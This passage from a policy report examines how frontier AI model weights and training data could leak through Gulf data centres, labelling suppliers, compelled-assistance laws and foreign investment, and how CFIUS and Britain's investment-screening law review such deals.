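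Most of these safeguards make an accidental or opportunistic leak less likely, and the checks on customers make it harder for a Chinese company to rent the machines under another name. The penalties would deter a company that wants to keep working with Microsoft. They would do less to deter a government that badly wanted the weights, because it could afford to pay and no arbitrator could undo the copying.

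In July 2024 two Republican committee chairmen asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's links to China before the deal went further. By December the US government had approved exports of advanced chips to a site in the Emirates that Microsoft itself would run. The export licence required Microsoft to bar people with specified ties to China and other restricted countries from the site.

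In the most serious later report, the *Financial Times* said in late 2025 that US agencies had received intelligence in 2022 about technology that G42 had supplied to Huawei. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, the Chinese military had used the technology to extend the range of air-to-air missiles. If this is right, technology passed from G42 through a commercial partner to the Chinese military, which is the route American officials feared. But the allegation concerns events before Microsoft's investment and does not involve an American AI model.

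There is no public evidence that G42 has passed a Microsoft or OpenAI model to anyone. But there is no published audit of the safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether they work or nobody has tested them.

### American models in the Gulf

Hosting in the Gulf has since grown well beyond this deal. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. G42 was to build it, and OpenAI and the American software company Oracle were to operate it, with the first 200 megawatts planned for 2026. In November 2025 Elon Musk's xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

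Some closed weights are presumably already in the region. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using its chips in the Emirates to provide models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Running these models on the chips requires a copy of the weights.

The American debate has been mostly about chips. In May 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that smuggling was easy to detect because modern server racks are so big and heavy that an inspector can count them. Counting racks is a good way to detect missing chips, but it cannot detect stolen model weights, because a thief can copy them without moving any hardware.

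Supporters of the Gulf projects argue that if American companies stay away, the Gulf states will buy Chinese chips and build on Chinese models, and that an American operator on site can insist on American rules. Both points seem right, and the second implies that a site is safer when the local partner supplies only the building and power than when it also runs the servers. But a host government with the power to enter the building can override this division of work, so an American operator gives more protection against a careless or corrupt partner than against the host government.

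The foreign sites arguably hardly matter yet, because a state that wants the weights will take the easiest route. If it can break into a developer's systems in California, it doesn't need the help of a technician in Abu Dhabi.

### How well can developers protect weights at home?

RAND defined five security levels for model weights, graded by the kind of attacker that a developer can probably keep from stealing them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, explains the method. The researchers first listed 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated how feasible each would be for different classes of attacker.

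| Level | Attacks that the developer can probably stop | Rough size of such an attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
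| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

An attack that a developer must stop at SL4 may cost ten times as much as one at SL3, but an attack at SL5 may cost a hundred times as much as one at SL4. Protection is also less certain at SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft set of requirements for AI data centres, says only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" such operations.

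On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on reviews of security at OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main finding, from two people familiar with the matter, that both companies are at SL3 or just below it. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) gives a slightly harsher account of the same report, placing both below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies, said on the record that neither was fully at SL3. Reuters could not verify the report.

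Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to a precise grade, since an outside reviewer can miss both effective controls and weaknesses.

Anthropic's documents nevertheless support the general finding. Its February 2026 risk report says that stopping state attackers with capabilities such as new, unknown software flaws "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Anthropic's protections are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. The report also excludes "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so "at or just below SL3" sounds about right based on Anthropic's description.

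Anthropic repeated the exclusion in August and said that no frontier developer meets the higher standard, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report. Anthropic knows its own systems, but it has presumably not inspected its competitors'. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of developers' internal models, also puts frontier companies at roughly SL3.

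Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights. One requires a second employee to approve access, which stops a single corrupt employee. Another rejects commands from unapproved network locations, so a stolen password is useless on the thief's own computer. These controls should also work abroad against an attacker who comes in over the network, but they help much less against someone who can physically open the server. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders can't judge how strong they are.

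Anthropic expects the problem to get harder, partly because new computing sites belong to providers whose security varies. It also says that closing other routes, including distillation, makes stealing model weights more attractive. This seems right, and is a reason to protect the weights better before defences against distillation start to work well.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. The company does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This argument is stronger for pausing development than for security, because a developer can protect its own weights better even if its rivals do not. Doing so takes money and time, however,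 and a rival that skips the work may move ahead. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the developers could do much more and that governments should make them.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to its next model, partly to improve security, and said that the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Six weeks may be enough to fix known weaknesses, but it is not enough to get from SL3 to SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5, which implies that the task is too big for one company. If developers reach SL4 at home, their foreign sites will matter much more, because states that can no longer get into the sites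 in California will look for less secure ones abroad.

### Suppliers as a way in

Companies that provide labelled data work for several developers at once. Their workers see what each developer wants its model to learn, how it defines a good answer, and sometimes an unreleased model. Developers take this exposure seriously when a rival is involved. After Meta agreed to buy 49% of the labelling company Scale AI in June 2025, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties with Scale.

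Mercor, an American start-up, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for leading AI developers. In 2026 hackers broke into it after someone planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* reports that the breach exposed the data Mercor sells, along with internal data that criminals could use to impersonate its experts. Mercor reportedly paid a ransom, according to the newsletter, but it was unclear whether the hackers would release or sell the data anyway. The attackers reached the developers' data through one of Mercor's own suppliers, which no developer had chosen or checked. The ransom suggests ordinary crime, and nothing public links the theft to a state.

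At Anthropic, contractors for labelling companies exploited a vulnerability in a data-collection platform to obtain an access key. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip and fixed the vulnerability the same day, but it had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took weights or customer data. An intruder with such a key can query a model, and so could distil it, but can't copy its weights.

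The number of people involved makes this hard to prevent. According to ai.rud.is, roughly 50,000 people did feedback work for Anthropic through such suppliers in the year to April 2026, and only the suppliers had vetted them. A foreign intelligence service would not need a highly skilled agent to infiltrate this workforce. Neither the Mercor breach nor the misused key is evidence of state action, but a state could use the same routes and would probably be less conspicuous.

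### Laws that compel a partner to help

An honest partner may still have to hand over the models and data it holds. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to assist intelligence work. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for that help, and another article lets officials detain people for up to 15 days for obstructing them.

Lawyers disagree about how far China's National Intelligence Law reaches. In 2018 the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued for Huawei that the law does not let the state order a company to plant spying tools in its equipment, and does not apply to the company's foreign subsidiaries. Article 8 supports a narrow reading, because it requires intelligence work to respect people's lawful rights. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that the wording matters less than whether a company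 could refuse, and he thought it could not, because no independent court would protect it from the Communist Party. Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation project China Law Translate, has argued that foreigners read too much into article 7, which is a general statement of duty. But he too sees the lack of checks on the security services as the real problem.

Clarke and Daum make the stronger case. Other laws are also more specific than article 7. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security bodies, and this requirement would plainly cover a data centre in China. A foreign developer should assume that the state can obtain anything the developer's Chinese partner can read. There appears to be no public case of Chinese officials using article 7 to extract an AI model, but such an order would be secret, so the lack of one is weak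 reassurance.

The Gulf governments have similar power over companies on their territory, even if a contract provides for arbitration in London. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would create "data embassies", data centres on its soil governed by another country's law. Estonia has kept backups of government data in Luxembourg on similar terms since the late 2010s. A data embassy would help a developer refuse a legal demand, but only if the host government honoured the arrangement.

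Foreign partners worry about American law for similar reasons. The CLOUD Act of 2018 confirms that a provider under US jurisdiction must produce data it controls even if the data is stored abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel communications companies to help it monitor foreigners outside the United States, without a separate warrant for each target. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never give French citizens' data to US authorities without France's agreement.

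The American powers come with checks that the Chinese ones lack. A judge has to approve a warrant for stored messages, a special court reviews the surveillance programme each year, and companies have fought orders in public and sometimes won. These checks matter, but they protect foreigners less, since many of the safeguards in section 702 are for Americans. The powers mainly cover messages and customer records, so they are more likely to expose a foreign partner's data than a developer's weights, unless the developer stores its weights in an American company's cloud. If the customer alone holds the encryption keys, the cloud company cannot give any government readable data, at least while the data is only in storage.

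The US government can also cut off foreign partners' access to models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Although the order did not require anyone to disclose anything, a foreign hospital or ministry that had built a service on one of these models lost access to it through no fault of its own. That risk gives foreign partners a reason to want a copy of the weights under their own control.

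## How does foreign investment expose models and data?

Investors gain access to an AI company's models and data through what the company shows them to win their investment and through the contracts it signs along with the share sale. Owning shares does not by itself give them access. The best available study suggests that foreign investors learn from the American start-ups they fund, but there appears to be no public case of a stolen AI model being traced to a foreign investor.

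### What a fund could see

A hypothetical American start-up makes AI software for reading medical scans. It holds radiologist-labelled scans of 1.2 million patients and has trained its own model on them. It sells 8% of its shares for $20 million to a fund whose main backer is a foreign state. The fund also gets a board observer seat, which lets its representative attend board meetings and speak, but not vote.

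The table shows what the fund could see at each stage. The last four rows apply only if the two sides later agree to more, the company fails or its staff leave.

| Stage | What the fund could see | Technical access? | Terms that narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First meeting | Slides and a demonstration | No | Nothing secret in the slides |
| Due diligence (an investor's checks before a deal) | Test results, design documents, perhaps code and sample scans | Often some | An outside expert reads the code and reports only conclusions |
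| Information rights | Accounts, budget, list of shareholders | No | Financial reports only, with no right to inspect systems |
| Observer seat | Board papers on products, failed trials, security and key staff | Seldom | The observer misses the technical items and their papers |
| Side agreement, such as a trial in the state's hospitals | The model itself, if it runs on the hospitals' servers | Yes | The model stays on the start-up's servers |
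| Rescue loan or bankruptcy sale | Whatever secures the loan or goes on sale | Yes | The loan excludes weights and scans |
| Full acquisition | Everything | Yes | Almost none after the sale |
| Hiring the team | What the engineers remember | Know-how only | The fund promises not to recruit them |

The fund may get its best look at the technology before it has paid anything, because the start-up wants to impress it. A serious investor has good reason to ask whether the model works and whether the company may lawfully use the scans. The start-up can answer both questions without handing over the weights. To show how well the model works, it can run the fund's test images itself and return the results.

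A company should take extra care with sample scans, even after removing the names, because patients may still be identifiable. In 2019, researchers at the Mayo Clinic reported that face-recognition software correctly matched 83% of 84 volunteers to faces reconstructed from their MRI scans.

Venture investors often refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement before a first meeting, because they see many similar companies. A start-up that shows them its secrets anyway may lose trade secret protection.

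After the deal, the fund mostly gets information about the business. From board papers, it would learn which hospitals supply the scans, which experiments failed and when the start-up will run out of cash. That could help a rival or a would-be buyer, but nobody could run the model with it. Template contracts from the National Venture Capital Association, the US trade body, let a company withhold trade secrets from board observers and require observers to leave the room. These terms matter a lot because an observer usually owes the company only what the contract requires, whereas a director has a legal duty of loyalty to it.

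The size of an investor's stake is a poor predictor of how much access the investor gets. According to the investment-services company Allocations, court disclosures from early 2025 indicated that Google held about 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights, board seat or board observer. The fund in the example holds a smaller share but would receive much more information.

Side agreements can give an investor much more than its shares do. If the fund introduces the imaging start-up to the foreign state's hospitals and the start-up puts its model on their servers, it exposes the weights just as any company does when it licenses a model abroad. Anthropic's suppliers also own shares in it, and Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, points out that their supply and financing contracts give them rights that their shares do not. Those rights concern payments and deliveries, not models.

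### Who is behind the fund

A venture fund's managers choose the companies it invests in, and its limited partners supply most of the money. Limited partners usually receive reports on the fund's performance and have no say in individual deals. Some negotiate additional rights, such as the right to invest directly alongside the fund, which may involve them in due diligence.

You can tell little about the source of a fund's money from where its managers are based. Oriza Ventures, for example, is based in Santa Clara, California, but belongs to a large Chinese state-owned group, according to *Fencing Off Silicon Valley* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2020). Two of its funds support entrants to a start-up contest connected to China's talent programmes.

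A passive investor can also become active. In 2017 the private equity firm Canyon Bridge bought Imagination Technologies, a British designer of graphics and AI chips, with money from China Reform Holdings, a Chinese state-owned investor. In April 2020 China Reform tried to put four representatives on Imagination's board, but dropped the plan after British politicians objected.

The imaging start-up could ask the fund to name its large limited partners and promise not to pass them technical information. In *Secure Innovation for investors*, Britain's protective security agency, NPSA, advises investors to vet their co-investors too, and to consider writing security requirements into the funding agreement. A promise like this is hard to enforce against a foreign state, but it makes clear that passing the information on is a breach.

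### When a company is sold, fails or loses its staff

A buyer of the whole company lawfully gets its weights, scans and code. The seller can delete data before the sale, but the data may be much of what the buyer is paying for. In 2019, US officials forced the Chinese majority owner of PatientsLikeMe, an online network for patients, to sell its stake.

A company short of cash has less power to refuse investors' terms. Akcigit and colleagues describe Kateeva, a Californian maker of equipment for manufacturing display screens, which raised $88 million in 2016, mostly from Chinese investors, two of whom were also customers. In late 2019 it borrowed $15 million from a Chinese finance firm to avoid bankruptcy, and the loan led to Chinese investors taking control of the board. Many of the original executives left, though no theft is reported.

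Those running a bankruptcy sale have to raise money for creditors, and data may be one of the few things left to sell. The genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025 holding data on about 15 million customers, and its co-founder's non-profit outbid an American drug company for it. Hospitals' contracts with the imaging start-up could require it to delete their scans if it fails, which would probably protect patients better than any promise from the fund.

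An investor can also hire a company's staff instead of buying its shares. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the American start-up Inflection AI and paid about $650 million, largely for a licence to its models, without buying the company. No foreign state was involved, but a foreign company could try the same thing. A board observer who had attended a year of meetings would know which engineers to approach.

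### Do investors take technology?

*China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (Brown and Singh, 2018), the Pentagon study that drew Washington's attention to the subject, found that Chinese investors took part in a record 10 to 16% of all venture deals from 2015 to 2017. This is a share of deals, so a round counts the same whether a Chinese investor supplied 5% of the money or all of it. The figure also doesn't measure what the investors learned.

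The executive summary notes that Chinese investors were choosing the same technologies as American investors. That fits both a state plan to acquire important technology and a wish to make money. Singh later co-wrote a proposal that lists investment among China's legal ways of extracting technology and puts hacking and industrial espionage in a separate, illicit group (Manuel, Singh and Paine, *Compete, Contest and Collaborate*, 2019).

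The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns in *Protecting U.S. Emerging Technology Companies from Investment by Foreign Threat Actors* (2024) that hostile investors may route money through intermediaries, take small stakes to escape attention, or ask for sensitive data during due diligence with no intention of investing. Some American and European companies have alleged that China-based investors withdrew their offers after getting proprietary data in this way. The chief executive of an American start-up told Congress that some Chinese venture firms may pay employees of US start-ups for technology and then fund competitors.

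The bulletin's most detailed case is a British company that agreed to a Chinese takeover and began handing over technology in exchange for part of the price. The buyer then abandoned the deal, leaving the company facing bankruptcy. This matches what MI5 head Ken McCallum said in 2022 about Smith's Harlow, an aerospace engineering company. The case is a good reason not to hand over technology before a sale is complete, although the company did not make AI.

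These are allegations, and the bulletin gives too little detail to check most of them. NCSC concedes that some of its warning signs are "also routine legal tactics". Ordinary funds use offshore companies for tax reasons, and all investors ask for data.

The best attempt to measure the effect is *Cross-border venture capital and reverse technology flows* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2024), which studied investments in US start-ups by 344 foreign companies from 32 countries between 1976 and 2015. The patent office sorts inventions into technology classes. For each class where a country's companies had invested in a start-up, the paper compared the country's patenting after the first investment with its patenting in a similar class where they had never invested.

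After the investment, patent applications by a country's inventors rose 17% relative to the comparison class, and citations of patents in the class rose 31%. The classes showed no significant difference in the five years before the investment. The investing companies also cited the start-ups' patents more often afterwards. The estimated effects were two to three times as large for Chinese investors, but those estimates are based on a fairly small number of recent deals.

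The paper calls these results correlations. If a technology becomes promising, a country's companies might invest in it abroad and invent more of it at home without learning anything from the start-ups. To test this, the paper also compares investing countries with similar countries that had not invested in the same class, and finds similar results. That makes a worldwide boom a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a national one. For example, a Chinese government plan to promote a technology might well produce both more investment and more patents.

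Even if investment did cause the increase, most of what the study measures could be lawful learning. Patents are public, and someone who stole technology would have little reason to cite the owner's patents. The data also covers investments by companies, not sovereign funds, and ends in 2015, before today's large language models existed. Knowledge flows were larger in classes that include patents under a federal secrecy order, which is a reason for concern about sensitive technology but not evidence of theft.

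Case studies don't fill the gap. Akcigit and colleagues report that Skyline Software Systems, a Virginia company whose mapping software has military uses, took money from a Chinese company in 2013. Skyline's Chinese partner later displayed the technology on its website under "military and national defense". This worryingly suggests military customers, but the partner may have had a licence. In Ding's case, the engineer himself sought investors, including at the event run by MiraclePlus, after he had copied the files.

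Foreign investment probably moves knowledge abroad, and the imaging start-up should expect its investor to learn from it. There is much less evidence that investors steal technology, though a company that is still raising money has a particular reason not to disclose a theft by a shareholder.

### Gulf stakes in the leading developers

MGX, an Abu Dhabi firm founded by G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, may be the largest foreign state investor in American AI developers. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42. MGX owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). It was aiming to manage more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026).

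Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, reports that MGX co-led a $30 billion round for Anthropic and a $122 billion round for OpenAI, and joined a $20 billion round for xAI. MGX bought more Anthropic shares when the company went public in November 2026. At the closing price on 19 November, its Anthropic stake had gained about $20 billion.

Other states have invested too. Qatar's sovereign fund joined three Anthropic funding rounds between September 2025 and May 2026, Zawya reported. Singapore's two state investors, GIC and Temasek, both invested in the last of these rounds, which GIC co-led (GIC, 2026).

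Abu Dhabi first acquired a stake in Anthropic through the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had owned Anthropic shares. In 2024, FTX's administrators sold about $500 million of those shares to a company owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. CNBC reported at the time that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds.

By July 2025 Anthropic was seeking investment from the Gulf. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in a leaked message to staff that this would "enrich dictators", but said that never letting a bad person benefit was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on" (The Decoder, *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*). According to WIRED, he also wrote that the prospect of more money in later rounds could give such investors some soft power. That seems a more realistic worry than an investor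 stealing the model weights, because a company that needs more money from a fund may find it hard to refuse the fund's request for a data centre.

Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accuses Anthropic of a double standard because its May 2026 policy paper warned of authoritarian governments without mentioning that Abu Dhabi owns part of the company. This is a fair criticism of the paper, but Biddle does not claim that MGX obtained technology.

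Outside shareholders' voting rights, at least, are weak. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the company's founders 50.1% of the general vote, leaving 49.9% for everyone with ordinary voting shares. The general vote elects only three of the seven directors, and a trust with no financial stake elects the other four, Zinner explains. So even if all the outside shareholders voted together, they could not elect a director against the founders' wishes. OpenAI's non-profit foundation has appointed the company's directors since a reorganisation in October 2025, and xAI is part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls.

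Voting rights don't determine what company information an investor can see, though. Varghese gives the sums and valuations of MGX's deals, but not whether they included information rights or a board observer. An investor that co-leads a private round usually gets at least regular financial reports. Information rights normally end when a company goes public, and US securities rules then limit what the company can tell one shareholder before the others. Anthropic's public listing has probably reduced what MGX can learn as a shareholder, but OpenAI was still private in November.

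Holding stakes in three direct rivals creates a separate risk, because information from one is valuable to the other two. A private American fund would pose the same risk. But MGX's co-founder G42 is also building OpenAI's data centre in Abu Dhabi, which could expose the model weights.

Emirati influence may still grow. In November 2026 Sina, a Chinese news portal, carried a report that Emirati investors would probably be the largest in OpenAI's next funding round.

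### Anthropic's rule on who owns its customers

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies based in places where Anthropic does not sell its products, such as China. The rule applies wherever the owned companies operate (Anthropic, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). Anthropic was the first American AI company to set such a limit (Semafor, *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms*, 2025).

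Anthropic cited the laws that can compel Chinese companies to help the intelligence services, and the risk that these companies' foreign subsidiaries would use Claude for distillation. The rule applies to Anthropic's customers, not its shareholders, so it does not affect the Gulf funds.

A company's percentage stake can understate its control when it holds the stake through another company. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software company in Berlin. The Chinese company is entitled to only 36% of the Berlin company's profits, but it can outvote the other shareholders at both levels. Anthropic's rule also covers ownership structures that give control to an unsupported region, so it should apply here. It would not apply to the imaging start-up, even if the fund with 8% were Chinese, unless the fund had control in some other way.

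The rule is clear and probably stops honest companies, at some cost to Anthropic's sales. The distillation campaigns of 2026 suggest that it did much less against companies willing to lie, which can use false accounts to hide who owns them.

### When American money goes abroad

Investors can also pass knowledge to the companies they fund. Outbound investment means American money going into foreign companies. Besides money, a good venture firm helps recruit managers, introduces customers and tells founders which approaches have failed elsewhere. A well-known backer also makes it easier to hire engineers and raise more money.

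CSET counted 167 US investors in 401 deals with Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021, about 17% of all the deals it found. The rounds they joined raised $40.2 billion, but CSET could not separate the American share from other investors' money.

General business advice is not a trade secret, so most of this transfer is lawful. The transfer becomes misappropriation if the investor passes on confidential plans from another company in its portfolio. Advice and confidential information can be hard to tell apart in conversation. An investor who tells a founder in Beijing that a certain training method is a waste of money may be giving an opinion or repeating something heard at a San Francisco start-up's board meeting.

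Stopping American investment in Chinese companies deprives them of American investors' advice and contacts. It has less effect on their capital, because other investors can often replace the money. It also means that Americans learn less about Chinese companies.

### The case for foreign money

Some companies take foreign money because nobody at home will invest. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that Neurala, a Boston AI company that had worked for the US Air Force, got little response when it sought money from the American military. It then turned to an investment firm backed by a Chinese state-run company, and said it had kept its source code from the investor. Kateeva's American investors had also grown impatient before it turned to China. Blocking such a deal does not protect the technology if the company then fails.

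Akcigit and colleagues built a mathematical model of this trade-off. In the model, American entrepreneurs have ideas that would improve on the leading company's product. Some find funding at home. For the rest, a foreign company that lags behind can provide the money in return for a share of the profits and a faster flow of knowledge. If the foreign company decides that investing costs too much, nobody develops the idea. The government can raise that cost, which slows the flow of knowledge but also leaves some good ideas undeveloped.

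When the economic model was fitted to real data, the best policy was to lower the barriers to foreign investment. Raising them made sense only if losing technology did substantial military harm. In the data, US start-ups also patented more in a technology class after foreign investment in that class increased, though this too is a correlation.

The result depends on how many good ideas would otherwise go unfunded. A small company with expensive equipment and no profits for ten years might struggle to raise money elsewhere. Anthropic, which expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November 2026, could surely have managed without any particular sovereign fund. A leading model might also have a military value that few start-ups' products have. The argument for openness is therefore much stronger for the imaging start-up than for the leading developers.

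Foreign investors can also bring customers, and they lose money if the company does. MGX has $20 billion at stake in Anthropic, which gives it a reason not to damage the company. The prospect of losing money would restrain a fund that cares about returns, but it would do less to restrain a government that could use stolen weights in secret without affecting the share price.

Suspicion of foreign investors does harm even when no government blocks a deal. NCSC warns that a start-up may lose US government contracts or funding if a hostile investor gains a foothold, so a cautious founder may avoid any investor with a Chinese name or a Chinese limited partner. Most such investors may have no connection to a government beyond living under it. The bulletin's leading example was IDG Capital, an investment firm that the Pentagon had put on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2024. The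 Pentagon removed the firm that December, but other investors and founders had already had most of a year to avoid it.

Adam Segal, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told Congress that the United States had to block the flow of critical technologies "while not inflicting self-harm" (Segal, 2017). The imaging start-up could take the $20 million and remove most of the danger by keeping the scans and weights away from the investor. Refusing the investment would also protect it from losing secrets in board meetings, but the start-up would have to find the money elsewhere.

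## Which deals can governments review, change or block?

Governments can review a foreign investment for risks to national security, attach conditions to it or stop it. Many can also make an investor sell shares it already owns, although the investor keeps what it has learned. In the US, this is the job of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that the Treasury chairs.

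### Which investments CFIUS can review

Until 2018 CFIUS could review only deals that gave a foreign investor control of an American business. That year Congress let it also review smaller stakes in businesses that work with critical technologies, run certain critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data. Critical technologies are mostly items on the American export-control lists.

CFIUS can review a foreign investment of any size in a sensitive business if it gives the investor a board seat, an observer seat or access to technical information that isn't public. It can also review the investment if the investor gets a say, other than by voting shares, in how the company handles its technology or data.

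The state-backed fund buying 8% of the imaging start-up would get an observer seat, so CFIUS can review the deal if the start-up is a sensitive business. That probably depends on how many patients' scans it holds. Health data counts as sensitive if a company has held it on more than one million people at any time in the past twelve months, or plans to as part of its main product. The start-up has scans of 1.2 million patients. If it had 900,000 and no plans to pass a million, CFIUS probably couldn't review the deal unless the start-up's software was itself a critical technology.

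Only people whom the data can identify count towards the one-million threshold. Anonymised data still counts if anyone in the deal can reverse the anonymisation, which the Mayo Clinic study suggests is possible with some scans. CFIUS may also have no power over a fund's deal if an American manager makes all the decisions and the foreign state only supplies money.

### Filing, timetable and outcomes

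Filing is usually voluntary. It is compulsory if the company would need an export licence to send its critical technology to the investor's country. It is also compulsory if an investor buys at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business and a foreign government holds at least 49% of the investor. The fine for failing to file can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. The imaging start-up probably doesn't have to file, since the fund is buying only 8% and ordinary medical software seldom needs an export licence.

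Parties that don't have to file with CFIUS may want to do so anyway. Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, the government can reopen it only in special circumstances, such as a false statement by the parties or a serious breach of the conditions. Without clearance, the government can still intervene years later. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, a Californian maker of video-display equipment, more than five years after Suirui bought it.

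A short filing, called a declaration, is free and gets an answer within 30 days. CFIUS reports that it cleared 92 of the 140 declarations it assessed in 2025 and asked for a full filing, called a notice, in 36 cases. A notice starts a review of up to 45 days. CFIUS can then investigate for another 45 days, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances. If it refers the deal to the president, he has 15 days to decide.

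CFIUS often addresses a risk through a mitigation agreement, which sets conditions on the investment. The agreement might require the imaging start-up to keep its scans in the United States, let only named employees open them and limit what it tells the fund's observer. The start-up could put the same terms in its own contract with the fund, but under a mitigation agreement CFIUS can inspect the company and fine it for a breach.

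Only the US president can prohibit a deal or order a sale. In 2025 he did so for two of the deals notified to CFIUS that year. Parties dropped seven others because CFIUS found no adequate conditions or because the parties refused the ones it proposed. Courts can't review the president's security findings, but an appeals court ruled in 2014 that a company must be able to see and answer the unclassified evidence.

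### PatientsLikeMe

In 2017 PatientsLikeMe, an American online network for patients, raised $100 million. iCarbonX, a Chinese company that used AI to analyse genetic and other health data, took a majority stake. CNBC reported in April 2019 that CFIUS was forcing iCarbonX to sell its stake. UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer, bought PatientsLikeMe that June.

Nobody publicly accused iCarbonX of misusing the data. CFIUS must keep its cases confidential and did not explain its reasons, but the most obvious concern was the medical information of roughly 700,000 users. The one-million-person threshold applies only to stakes that do not give the investor control, so CFIUS can review a takeover however few people the data covers.

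The order to sell came about two years after the investment. If iCarbonX had copied the records in that time, selling its shares would not have removed the copies. The sale did stop iCarbonX from getting new data, but at a cost to the company, because the deadline left the seller little bargaining power.

### The 2025 figures and the fast track

CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, up from 325 the year before, according to *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. *National Security* (2026), a blog post for deal lawyers, puts the peak at about 440 filings in 2022. CFIUS cleared 67% of the 2025 deals within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting days when government funding had lapsed. It attached conditions to 25 of the 207 notices.

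Investors from China, including Hong Kong, accounted for 87 notices to CFIUS from 2023 to 2025, more than those from any other country, followed by Emirati investors with 61. These figures overstate the number of deals because CFIUS counts a notice again when the parties withdraw and refile it. Difficult cases are the most likely to be refiled.

The Treasury announced the Known Investor Program, a fast track for trusted investors, in May 2025. Under the program, CFIUS would examine investors in depth before they had a deal to file. It was still a pilot in September 2026, when a senior official said it should open early in 2027, according to The National's *US expects to roll out fast track foreign investment programme* (2026).

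The proposed criteria for the CFIUS Known Investor Program do not limit it to particular countries. They cover an investor's history with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties or "Adversary Countries", according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). The programme could suit the Gulf funds, which file often. MGX would be a hard case because its co-founder G42 used to work with Huawei. The programme should save time, but CFIUS will still have to read the contracts, because a trusted investor can negotiate far more access in one deal than in another.

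### Britain and the Manchester licence

Britain's National Security and Investment Act, which took effect in January 2022, requires investors to get government approval before buying more than 25% of a company in specified sectors, including certain kinds of AI. A deal completed without approval is void. The government can also review smaller stakes that give the investor material influence, and purchases of assets, including intellectual property.

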